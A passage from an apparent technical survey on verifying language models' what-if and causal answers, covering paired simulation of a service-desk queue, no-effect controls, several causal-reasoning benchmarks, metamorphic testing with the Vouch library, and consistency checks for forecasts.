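If the two runs are independent, the covariance of their averages is zero, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If both runs use the same random draws, a rush of customers in one is also a rush in the other, so the averages move together and the covariance is positive. When both averages have variance σ² and their correlation is *r*, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.95 cuts this variance to a twentieth of its value for independent runs, without changing the expected difference.

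For each customer at the desk, the program draws the time since the previous arrival and the amount of work the customer brings. Both runs use the same draws, and the clerk's speed only determines how long the work takes. Suppose the speed rises from 10 to 10.1 customers an hour, which lowers the mean time by 1.4 minutes. If the two runs instead drew their numbers independently, with 100,000 customers each, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 minutes, and the simulation would get the direction wrong about 11% of the time. Reducing that to 0.1% would take more than 600,000 customers per run.

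Paired runs can't get this direction wrong at all. When customers are served in order of arrival, each wait follows from the one before:

next wait = max(0, this wait + this service time − time until the next arrival)

A faster clerk shortens every service without changing when customers arrive, so no customer waits longer and each spends less time being served. The difference has the right sign from the first customer on, although sampling error still affects its size.

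Two runs with the same seed can still simulate different customers. If arrivals and services draw from a single random sequence, one extra draw in one run shifts every later draw. Giving arrivals and services separate sequences prevents this. Pairing can also make the difference between runs noisier than independent runs would when the change reverses how the outcome responds to the draws, because the covariance is then negative.

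### No-effect controls

The table gives five what-if questions about the desk, where the mean time is 30 minutes before the change.

| Change | New mean time | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk serves 12 an hour | 15 minutes | falls |
| 9 customers arrive an hour | 60 minutes | rises |
| Both rates double, to 16 and 20 | 15 minutes | falls |
| Both rates go up by one, to 9 and 11 | 30 minutes | stays the same |
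| The clerk calls the latest arrival first | 30 minutes | stays the same |

The last two questions are no-effect controls, which catch models that predict an effect for every change mentioned in a question. A control works best when the change looks relevant, so repainting the desk would be too easy. Calling the latest arrival first makes individual waits more uneven, so a model that conflates the spread with the mean will probably name a direction. The third question tests for the opposite error. The clerk is still busy 80% of the time, and a model that relies only on this share will wrongly answer that nothing changes.

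If the verifier simulates a control with two independent runs of a million customers each, the averages will differ by chance, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.38 minutes. With a threshold of half a minute, the verifier would label the change of calling order as a rise or a fall about 19% of the time and reject the correct answer, "no change".

Here too, pairing removes the noise, provided the program assigns the sequence of service times in the order that services begin, whichever customer is being served. The clerk then finishes services at the same moments under both calling orders, so the number of people present is always the same. Over any period that starts and ends with an empty desk, customers spend the same total time there, so the averages are equal apart from rounding. If each customer keeps a fixed service time instead, the two averages agree only in the long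 run.

Even so, a simulated difference near zero doesn't prove that there is no effect. For the calling order, that proof comes from Little's law. Without such a proof, an author can only say that any effect is smaller than the threshold.

### Passing by guessing

A direction test has few possible answers, so a model can often pass without understanding the question. Suppose the correct answer is "falls" for 60% of a test's questions, "rises" for 30% and "stays the same" for 10%. The table shows how often three simple strategies succeed if the questions are independent.

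| Strategy | One question | Five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the three labels at random | 33% | 0.4% |
| Pick "rises" or "falls" at random | 45% | 1.8% |
| Always answer "falls" | 60% | 7.8% |

A strategy that passes one question with probability *p* passes all *k* independent questions with probability *p*ᵏ. Setting the pass mark below 100% makes guessing more likely to succeed. On questions with only two possible directions, random guesses get at least 8 out of 10 right 5.5% of the time.

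The difficult condition to meet is that the questions be independent. Asking about clerks who serve 11, 12, 13 and 14 customers an hour is close to asking one question four times, because a model that predicts a faster clerk helps will pass them all. The test writer can vary which quantity changes and can also ask each question in reverse, such as by slowing the clerk from 12 customers an hour to 10. If each of the three labels is correct equally often, a model that always gives the same answer will pass only one third of the questions. When the labels can't be balanced, reporting the pass rate for each label separately reveals a model that always names the more common direction.

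### Effects that change sign

The size of a change can determine the direction of its effect. Suppose a clerk who hurries makes mistakes, and customers affected by them rejoin the line at once. At 12 services an hour, 10% go wrong, leaving 10.8 good ones. The mean time until a customer leaves for good is 1/(10.8 − 8) of an hour, or about 21 minutes, down from 30. At 14 an hour, 40% go wrong, leaving 8.4 good ones, and the mean time rises to 1/(8.4 − 8) of an hour, or 150 minutes. The question "What if the clerk worked faster?" therefore has to include the new speed, and the simulator has to run at that speed, because a smaller increase can have the opposite effect.

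Context can also reverse an effect, and economics has many examples. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference labels from published studies. Language models extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers that later appeared in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting and one of four labels: "+", "−", "None" if the result wasn't statistically significant, and "Mixed" if the main results pointed in different directions. Three economists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, rated a sample of 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the automatic quality filter.

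Averaged over the benchmark's tasks, 19 models identified 77.6% of the "+" findings and 64.0% of the "−" findings, but only 19.2% of the "None" findings. This doesn't show that they would fail no-effect controls equally often. The change of calling order at the desk has an effect of exactly zero, whereas "None" means a study couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, perhaps because it had too little data. Nobody can reliably predict from a short description of the setting whether a study will fail to detect an effect.

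The results also show that a model can give a constant answer without its accuracy revealing this. On the economics questions, Llama 3.2 1B got 57.0% right and the larger Llama 3.1 8B got 52.2%. The larger model scored higher on macro-F1, which weights every label equally however rare it is, with 0.287 against 0.183. If 57% of the correct answers were "+", a program that always printed "+" would have an accuracy of 57% and a macro-F1 of 0.18, so the small model probably answered "+" almost every time.

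To test context directly, Lee and colleagues gave models a finding from one study and asked for the sign of a comparable effect in another. Mean accuracy on these 415 pairs was 74.8%, not far above the 70.1% that a program would get by copying the sign from the first study. The difference lies in the 124 pairs where the two studies disagree:

| Information given to the model | Same sign in both studies | Different signs |
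|---|---|---|
| Second setting only | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| Second setting and the finding from the first study | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The related finding improved predictions when it carried over, but by less than it harmed them when it didn't. When the researchers secretly replaced the first study's sign with false ones, about half of the predictions changed depending on which false sign the models saw.

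The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.6% on the conflicting pairs, much better than average. Memory may have helped, because in a separate test it could name the title, an author and the journal of the source study for 53 of 68 findings. But it was not noticeably more accurate on those findings than on the others, and it still scored 82.2% on pairs whose second study came out after August 2025, compared with 90.6% on the main set.

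A model may also err more often in one direction. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,056 of the same findings on which supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different signs. Four language models assigned each side's expected sign without seeing the results. The published sign matched one side's expectation in 878 cases.

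Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the published sign was the one that supporters of intervention would expect. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had small gaps in the other direction. Matching the two groups of questions for subject and estimated difficulty still left an overall gap of 9.5 points.

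The accuracy gap between the two sides could have a cause other than ideology. The intervention side was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases, and the models chose it in 59.5% of the predictions that matched either side. A model with no political leaning would also do better on that side if it chose the more common answer when unsure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of published results may contribute. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to anyone who relies on the answers, and a single accuracy figure hides it.

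### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

So far, every question about the desk has been about an intervention, meaning what would happen on average under a new rule. A strict counterfactual is about a particular case that has already happened. To answer it, we infer the hidden circumstances of that case from the observations (abduction), change one thing, and recompute the outcome with everything else the same.

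Suppose three customers were waiting when the desk opened, and the third left after 24 minutes. How long would she have stayed if the clerk had been able to serve 12 customers an hour instead of 10? The faster clerk would have done the same work in 24 × 10/12 = 20 minutes. With that clerk, a third customer stays 3 × 5 = 15 minutes on average, but this average answers the question about an intervention, and these three customers took longer than average to serve. If a simulator has stored its random draws, we can answer such questions exactly for its simulated customers by rerunning the same draws with a new speed. For a real customer, we would first have to infer the draws.

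Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests of "counterfactual" reasoning omit this inference. If the question states every relevant quantity, the model only has to solve a new problem with one number changed. They therefore wrote each question in two versions, one of which hides a quantity. In one example, the model has to work out what eleven catering trays would cost, given that six cost $353.88 in total. Each tray costs $68, with a 14% discount on the food and an unstated service fee per tray.

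The food for six trays costs 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88, so the fees are $3.00, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays then cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78. The interventional version states the fee, so the model can skip to the last calculation.

Most of their questions are about short Python functions with a hidden input, and several hidden values may fit what the model is told. In a simplified example, the hidden input is a whole number *r* from 2 to 8. The function computes *x* + *r* if *r* is below 5 and *x* · *r* otherwise, then returns the last digit. It returned 4 for *x* = 2, so *r* is either 2 or 7. For *x* = 3, it would have returned 5 if *r* is 2 and 1 if *r* is 7. The verifier has to compute all the valid answers, and the strictest score requires the model to list every one. A direction test would also have to account for every possible *r*, because changing *x* from 2 to 3 raises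 the output if *r* is 2 but lowers it if *r* is 7.

Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 25–40% from the interventional to the counterfactual version for strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Accuracy on the word problems fell from 93.1% to 68.6% for GPT-4o and from 95.1% to 82.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The gap ranged from 7 to 25 points across the eight models in that comparison.

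Part of the gap may come from the extra steps needed to find the hidden value. On the code questions, a model can also lose credit by missing one of several valid answers. That can't explain the whole gap, though, because models also did worse on problems like the catering one, which has only one answer.

The same questions can serve as training data, because a program can check the answers. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on functions with simple if-else branches. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated written solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, they were rewarded only for listing exactly the right set of answers. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model.

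| Test questions | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else branches, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else code | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden inputs | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning generalized better than fine-tuning to new kinds of question, including word problems, where fine-tuning brought no improvement. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 44.4% of the familiar questions right after fine-tuning and only 20.2% after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its score on while loops but still failed on over nine in ten. According to a model judge that rated the written reasoning, the models trained by reinforcement learning usually followed the right plan on the harder questions but made mistakes in the calculations.

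### Stated direction and computed effect

When a model analyses data to estimate an effect, a verifier can check the direction it states in words or the number its code produces. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, compared the two. Their benchmark scores an analysis at four layers and never adds the scores together:

| Layer | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Method recognition | Did the model choose the right family of methods? | Compare with a reference label |
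| Design specification | Did it choose the right effect, variables and comparison group? | Compare with a reference design |
| Executable implementation | Does the code run? | Run it |
| Estimand recovery | Does the code return the effect the question asks for? | Compare with a reference estimate |

The last two layers use 100 synthetic scenarios. Each provides a research question and an artificial dataset with a known effect, and calls for one of four standard methods for estimating effects without a randomised trial. One of these is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in an untreated group from the change in a treated group. The model writes its code in R. An estimate passes if it is within 50% of the one that the benchmark's own code computes from the same data. This tolerance is very wide, but it also tests direction, because an estimate with the wrong sign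 is always more than 100% off.

Seven models made 700 attempts, and 426 of the programs ran. Of these, 66 (15.5%) failed the final check, 40 because their estimate fell outside the band and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. Narrowing the band to 10% raised the failure rate to 27.2%, while widening it to 100% lowered it only to 14.1%.

Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) accounts for more than half of these failures. Only 10 of its 45 programs that ran were right. Without Kimi, the failure rate is 31 in 381, or about 8%. Of the 94 Claude Opus 4.6 programs that ran, 88 were right.

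The failure rate also depends on the grader. An earlier version compared estimates with the effect built into the data, and 56.1% of the programs that ran failed. But in 58 of the 100 scenarios, that effect differs by at least 10% from what a correct analysis of the finite dataset gives. Changing the reference and improving how the grader finds the estimate lowered the failure rate to 15.5%. A language model still finds the estimate, and its pass-or-fail verdicts disagreed with a human's in 5 of 44 audited cases (about 11%), which is not small compared with 15.5%.

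Zhang and colleagues checked the stated direction of effect with two programs that search the response for keywords. The direction these programs found matched the true sign for 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones. If an analysis had a 50% chance of being correct, passing this check would therefore raise that chance to only 53%. Ranking the models by these scores gave an order almost unrelated to their ranking by correct estimates.

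This is weak evidence against direction tests in general, because the keyword programs were deliberately crude. An estimate within 50% of the reference has the same sign as the reference, so nearly all the correct analyses should have agreed with the true direction. The keyword programs missed about a third of these analyses, presumably because they parsed the text incorrectly. A required `direction` field would avoid that problem.

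Even with a better reader, a direction test would still pass some bad analyses. In an early trial, models from two companies returned the same estimate of 5.075, which had the right sign but was about three and a half times the reference value of 1.428. A wrong method can often get the direction right, so a direction test can't replace a check of the effect's size.

The paper also examines how much of the difficulty lies in choosing a design. It pairs 23 published studies with artificial datasets of the same structure. Nine models read a description of each study and committed to a design before seeing any data, then wrote Python code to carry it out. In a second condition, the models instead received the reference design, along with conventions such as how to calculate the standard error. A model passed if its estimate was within half a standard error of the reference and its standard error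 was about right.

When the models used their own designs, 15.0% of the runs passed, compared with 51.5% when they used the reference design and conventions. Many of the failures with the reference design were programs that didn't run. In the 66 cases where a model's code ran in both conditions, the pass rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. The setup was strict, allowing one attempt, limited output length and only a few libraries. None of GPT-4o's programs ran when it used its own designs.

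Claude models helped build the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Without those two, the pass rate still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. A repeat on six new studies gave a smaller rise, from 6.1% to 24.1%. But on the two studies for which the researchers had fixed every convention in advance, only the Claude models improved. This may be because the other models were weaker, or because the Claude models shared unstated habits with the systems that wrote the references.

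### Closed and open-ended what-if questions

Some what-if questions have no reference direction. For "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", one good answer might discuss slower growth of the mobile internet and another how people would arrange to meet. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions in a benchmark, WhatIfBench. A model judge, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into claims and causal links, checks whether the text supports each link, and scores the answer against a list of requirements written for that question.

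The same six models were given two tests with fixed answers. IfQA contains factual questions based on an imaginary assumption, and CounterBench has formal questions about a stated set of causes and effects. The table shows each score in percent, with the rank in brackets.

| Model | WhatIfBench (open-ended) | IfQA (closed) | CounterBench (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 (1) | 92.6 (2) | 83.6 (2) |
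| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 (2) | 91.9 (3) | 80.0 (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 (3) | 90.0 (5) | 78.3 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 (4) | 90.4 (4) | 85.7 (1) |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 (5) | 93.0 (1) | 76.7 (6) |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 (6) | 89.7 (6) | 80.0 (3) |

Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and last on CounterBench, so model rankings differ between the closed tests. They also differ from the ranking on the open-ended WhatIfBench, with a rank correlation of 0.37 for IfQA and 0.20 for CounterBench, where 1 would mean the same order. Six models are too few to estimate these correlations well, and only 3.3 points separate first from last on IfQA, so small score differences could change the order.

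The open-ended ranking is weakened by its reliance on a judge from the same company as the winner, but the order of the six models didn't change when Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5. The most common fault in low-scoring answers was a missing or unsupported causal link, which appeared in 49% to 70% of them, depending on the model. A direction test checks only the final label, so it would miss this fault whenever the label was correct.

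## Testing what-if answers when no reference answer exists

Numeric and direction checks need a reference answer, which is often unavailable. Without one, a verifier can still change the input in a known way and check that the outputs change or stay the same as any correct program's would. The rule linking the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing software this way in 1998, as Terragni recounts in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). Xin's audit of verifiers used the same idea when it rewrote answers without changing their value.

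*Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) gives a simple example. Every result of a search for universities in Taiwan should also appear in a search for universities in Asia, and the tester doesn't need the correct list for either. In general, for a program *f* and two inputs,

if *R*ᵢₙ(*x*₁, *x*₂), then *R*ₒᵤₜ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *R*ᵢₙ says that the second region contains the first, and *R*ₒᵤₜ says that the second list contains the first.

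### Three relations for the queue

Suppose a language model has written a program that takes the arrival rate, the clerk's speed and the calling order, and returns the mean time at the service desk. A tester who doesn't know the formula can still check three relations. A faster clerk can't make the mean time longer. Doubling both rates must halve the mean time, because everything at the desk then happens twice as fast. Calling the latest arrival first must leave the mean time unchanged. The table shows the mean times that two programs return, in minutes.

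| Change | Required effect | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk serves 12 an hour instead of 10 | no increase | 30 → 15 | 24 → 10 |
| Both rates double | half | 30 → 15 | 24 → 12 |
| The clerk calls the latest arrival first | no change | 30 → 30 | 24 → 24 |

The wrong program returns only the wait before service. It satisfies all three relations, and every number it returns is wrong.

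A fourth relation exposes the wrong program, because raising both rates by one an hour leaves the correct mean time at 30 minutes but moves the program's output from 24 to about 24.5. However, this relation comes from the formula, and a tester who has the formula can compute the reference answer directly. Any program that returns *c*/(μ − λ) for some positive constant *c* satisfies all four relations, so one with *c* = 2 passes even though it answers 60 minutes. Relations can extend a known answer to many other inputs, but the tester has to get that first answer another way. Here, working one case by hand is enough. With almost no arrivals, the mean time must be about 6 minutes, so *c* must be 1.

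If a relation holds for every correct program, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though not which. A pass doesn't prove that either is right. (When the program simulates random customers, both runs have to share their random draws, or chance alone can break the relation.)

### Relations on ordinary text

Relations that hold exactly are hard to find for text. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three older models, including GPT-4. One relation requires a model to give the same answer when a program paraphrases the input. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. Of more than 900 violations checked by hand, only 62% were real faults. Many of the others arose because the input was changed too much. For example, a misspelling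 meant to be harmless turned "capital" into "apitpul".

The test data had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also count the errors that the relations missed. In about 27% of tests, the relation held although the model's first answer was wrong. In another 10%, the first answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore missed almost three quarters of the wrong first answers, and a first answer that passed still had about a 34% chance of being wrong, compared with about 37% for all first answers. A model that misunderstands a passage will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way. Some answers counted as wrong may have been right, because one of the four tasks often has several correct answers and the researchers picked one at random as the label.

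### The history check

Simulation models often lack reference answers, and Raunak and Olsen (2021) argued that metamorphic testing suits them. The more usual test, a history check, runs the simulator on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with what happened. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* shows that simulators written by language models can pass this check and still mishandle changes that are absent from the recorded data.

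Suppose the clerk at the service desk has always served 10 customers an hour, and a generated program hard-codes that speed. The program reproduces every past day, but it still returns 30 minutes when the question specifies a clerk who serves 12 an hour.

The same thing happened with a loan-application process in which every applicant had taken exactly one day to fill in a form. One generated program ignored the recorded durations and always used one day. It reproduced all the recorded outcomes, but when a what-if question changed an applicant's time to one second, its answer was a full day late.

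### How Vouch tests the requested change

The paper's remedy is Vouch, a software library that decides whether to release each answer. First, Claude Haiku 5.5 turns the question into a structured change that specifies the recorded run, what to change, the new value, the time interval and the outcome to report. A contract check then compares this change with the tables in the process description and declines requests that, for example, name an unknown group of workers or set an impossible interval. The check can't catch a misreading that is valid in form, such as the right workers with the wrong hours, but Haiku misread only 7 of the 456 questions in the main test.

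Next, Vouch applies a history check to the run the question is about and requires an exact match. If the program passes, Vouch tests the requested kind of change. The table gives the main relations for workplace processes, where a case is one item moving through the process, such as a loan application.

| Requested change | What a correct simulator must do |
|---|---|
| A task takes longer or shorter | If the same kind of task changes for another case, that case's records change, and nothing earlier does |
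| Routing probabilities change | The cases that the new probabilities send another way switch route, and nothing before the first switch changes |
| A worker is unavailable | That worker starts no task during the interval |
| A group gets more workers | Nothing changes before the first task that had to wait for that group |
| A case disappears | Its records vanish, and nothing before its arrival changes |

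The researchers wrote these tests by hand from the rules in the process descriptions. None of the tests uses a reference answer, and Vouch never examines the answer itself when deciding whether to release it.

Vouch records each failure and uses it to decline later questions that ask the same program to make the same kind of change to the same target. It reuses a pass only for the same run. The complete rule for releasing an answer is:

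release ⇔ valid request ∧ history reproduced ∧ no recorded failure ∧ no failed test ∧ at least one passed test of the changed input

The last condition is necessary because some tests can't run, for instance when the records contain no other suitable case. Without it, Vouch would release answers it had never tested.

### New routing probabilities in the loan process

At some points, the loan process picks an application's route at random. The process description includes the random number behind each recorded decision, so a question about what would happen under different probabilities has one exact answer. For example, suppose an application takes route A if its random number is below the probability of A, and route B otherwise. An application with the number 0.5 takes A when that probability is 70% and switches to B when it drops to 30%.

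One question was when a particular case would end if a decision sent 30% of cases one way and 70% the other. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, or about 58 hours. Six programs that Claude models had built on a platform called OTF-Tools passed the history check but gave the recorded time of 47,253 seconds, or about 13 hours.

An unchanged time can be correct, because some of the questions are controls in which the change has no effect. Vouch therefore found the earliest decision that had to switch under the new probabilities. That decision belonged to a different case, and none of the six programs changed that case's records, so Vouch declined all six answers. The programs had ignored the stated probabilities, which never varied in the records.

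### What Vouch caught and what it cost

The benchmark has 547 test questions about loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and IT operations. Five language models wrote the 86 programs on three platforms. Separate reference simulators supplied the correct answers, which the researchers used only for scoring. Second implementations gave the same answers on all 456 questions in the main test. The other 91 concern changed or reworded rules.

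The table gives results for the 62 programs that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 built. Coverage is the share of the 7,056 program-question pairs for which a rule released an answer.

| Rule for releasing an answer | Coverage | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check and general tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Agreement with Haiku's own answer from reading the description | 66.7% | 33 |
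| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Vouch also declined 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1%. The history check accounted for 277 of these. The rest of Vouch declined the other 153, along with 202 wrong answers that the history check had missed.

All 202 came from OTF-Tools programs. On a second platform, five wrong answers passed the history check and five passed Vouch. Programs from the third platform, a coding agent, made no errors, so Vouch could only reject correct answers there. Changes of routing probability account for 195 of the original 277 errors. The general tests, which changed randomly chosen kinds of input and checked for a response, removed only two more wrong answers than the history check. The gain therefore depends on someone writing a test for the right rule.

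Vouch removed 272 wrong answers, 158 of them because of the record of past failures. Retesting the program for every question would have caught the same errors and released 71 more correct answers, but it would have needed 1.92 extra program runs per question instead of 1.54.

Claude models helped write both the reference simulators and the tested programs, so a shared misreading of the rules could go unnoticed. The process descriptions also include every random number, which no real business would know in advance.

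### Comparison with model judges

A judge can reduce its errors by declining more answers, so the researchers compared judges at equal coverage. They took each judge's most confident verdicts, up to the number of answers Vouch released. The table gives, for three judges based on Haiku, the share of released answers that were wrong.

| What the Haiku judge did | Answers in the sample | Judge | Vouch |
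|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules, code, question and answer | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Judged the program once for each run | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Could also run the program | 679 | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Stronger judges tied with Vouch, but the samples were too small to show whether either was better. Sonnet judged 101 answers by reading and 32 with the option of running the program, and neither it nor Vouch released a wrong one. Three open-weight models also did not differ significantly from Vouch, and none of these samples contained more than four wrong answers. With its own cut-off, Sonnet released 95 of the 101 answers it judged by reading, all correct, while Vouch released 85. No errors in 95 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

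Judges that could run the program often didn't. Haiku ran it for 41.8% of its answers, and Sonnet for 11 of 50.

### After a rule change

The researchers then added one worker to a group and ran the old programs on questions about the new process. The programs answered 93.9% of the questions, and 47.1% of those answers were wrong. Every program failed the history check on every run, so Vouch withheld all the answers, including the correct ones. Releasing only the answers that matched Haiku's own reading of the description answered 47.4% of the questions with no errors.

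Vouch performed better when the researchers reworded the rules without changing their meaning. It released 72.1% of the answers, none of them wrong, while the history check alone released 77.5%, including 35 wrong answers.

### Swapping the treatments in a clinical trial

Vouch relies on written rules for how a process works, and no such rules exist for predicting how well a new drug will do. Even so, if the two groups in a trial swap treatments, the predicted difference between them must change sign. Koyun (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, and the sign reversed in 86% of comparisons. In the rest, at least one of the two predictions must have been wrong, unless both were zero.

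Koyun also had real trial results and found a weakness like that of the history check. A conventional statistical model had 21% less squared error than a constant guess, and 30% less when Koyun trained it without any information about the treatment. Its apparent ability to predict treatment effects came from learning which kinds of trial tend to show large differences, and the drug information made its predictions worse. Sonnet did use the treatment information, which lowered its squared error by 20%.

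### Perturbing a database query

A database query can run without errors and still ask for the wrong thing. Dai, Xiu and Niyato (2025), in *From Graph Retrieval to Schema Realization*, test a generated query by altering one part at a time, such as dropping a filter or replacing an entity with another of the same type. If the results barely change, that part may not be doing its job. For the original results *B* and the results *B*ₖ of *m* altered queries, the score is

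*R* = (1/*m*) · Σₖ |*B* ∩ *B*ₖ| ÷ |*B* ∪ *B*ₖ|

Each fraction is 1 if the two sets of results are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The system tries up to three alterations and rejects or revises the query if the score exceeds 0.8.

One question was which stadiums had not hosted a concert. The generated query returned three stadiums, and without its "no concert" filter it returned all nine. The overlap was 3/9, or 0.33, so the filter affected the result and the query passed.

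With this check, the system correctly answered 64.18% of 994 questions about 20 databases, compared with 60.53% without it. The gain of 3.65 points fell to 1.2 points at a threshold of 0.6 and to 1.8 points at 0.9.

Unlike the relations for the queue, this one can fail for a correct query. If every river in a database is longer than 100 kilometres, a correct query for rivers over that length returns the same results without its length filter. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect a fault but doesn't prove one.

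The check can also miss real faults. It can alter only what the query contains, so if a query omitted the "no concert" condition, there would be no such filter to drop. In another case, the system had to list Akira Kurosawa's films after 1960. Its query compared the release date with the text "1960" instead of comparing years, but the query passed because none of the alterations changed that value.

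Changing the data instead of the query can expose other faults, but it requires a reference query. In an example from *SpotIt* (2025), a generated query and the benchmark's own query return the same date of birth on the supplied database, but SpotIt found another database on which their results differ. Agreement on one database has the same weakness as a history check, since the data may not include a case that reveals the difference.

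### Consistency between forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast until the event has happened or failed to happen. A verifier can, however, check immediately whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten relations, including these:

| Events | Relation |
|---|---|
| A and its opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
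| A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| B if A happens | P(A) · P(B if A) = P(A and B) |

The last relation applies to what-if forecasts. If a model assigns a 50% chance to a tax passing and a 40% chance to prices rising if it passes, it has to assign a 20% chance to both happening.

Researchers measure the size of a violation by treating the probabilities as betting prices and calculating the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with stock returns. A model put the probability of one range of returns at 0.4000 and of the next range at 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 for the two combined. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each separate range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a unit of the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, which leaves a profit of 0.0111.

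Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 such events, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

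*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better consistency, with excellent results for most models on two measures. The choice of relations may explain part of the difference. Adding events to the measure that Andrews and Sarkar use can never lower the guaranteed profit, so a forecaster can look consistent just because the test covers few relations.

Consistent forecasts can also be useless. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the test on opposites, and one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% passes every consistency test. In tests of models from 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error depended heavily on the relation: it was 0.92 for the what-if relation on one set of questions and −0.36 for opposites on another. Adjusting a forecaster's probabilities to satisfy one relation did not reliably make them more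 accurate. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training on real outcomes made forecasts more consistent, although the training did not target consistency.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of correcting the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1. Three of them had these effects:

| Correction | Inconsistency removed | Change in Brier score |
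|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | 100% | −2.8% |
| Prompt a language model without special training | 100% | +4.0% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | 83–86% | −9.3% |

The prompted model removed every measured inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model improved accuracy most, although it left some inconsistencies. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, the improvement fell to 2.7%. The relations show that two probabilities conflict but not which one to change, and the evidence in the reasoning can help with that choice.

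## Combining checks, generating them and using their verdicts

Most verifiers run several checks on each answer, so they also need a rule for combining the results into one verdict. The choice of rule affects how many correct answers the verifier rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts.

### Four ways to combine results

The strictest rule accepts an answer only if every check passes. In the example of the faster clerk at the service desk, it rejects "15, minutes, rises" because the direction is wrong, even though the number is right.

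A verifier that runs its checks in stages and stops at the first failure accepts the same answers as one that runs them all, but takes less time. A schema check takes almost no time, and if an answer fails it, the verifier can skip a long simulation. However, a verifier that stops early reports only the first fault it finds, much as the code fences in Verma's retry loop hid the length violations.

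A weighted score adds points for each check that an answer passes. It helps pick the best of several answers because it can rank answers that all have some fault. It is less suitable for a yes-or-no decision. With equal weights, "15, minutes, rises" and "25, minutes, falls" both score two out of three, so a cut-off of two would accept both.

The fourth option, abstention, is for cases where a check can't reach a verdict. A cautious verifier rejects if any check rejects, accepts if all accept, and otherwise returns no verdict. Adding checks lowers coverage. If each of five checks independently reaches a verdict on 95% of answers, all five reach one on only 77%.

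A verifier can also abstain on purpose when its verdict is likely to be wrong. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compares two ways of training with unreliable verifiers. With symmetric errors, one method trained on 87% of cases, 8.4% of which were errors, while a more selective method trained on 41%, 6.8% of which were errors. Per 1,000 cases, the selective method included about 45 fewer errors and 414 fewer good cases. It produced a model that was 1.8 percentage points more accurate, though losing that many good cases is a poor trade if each one is valuable.

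### How the errors add up

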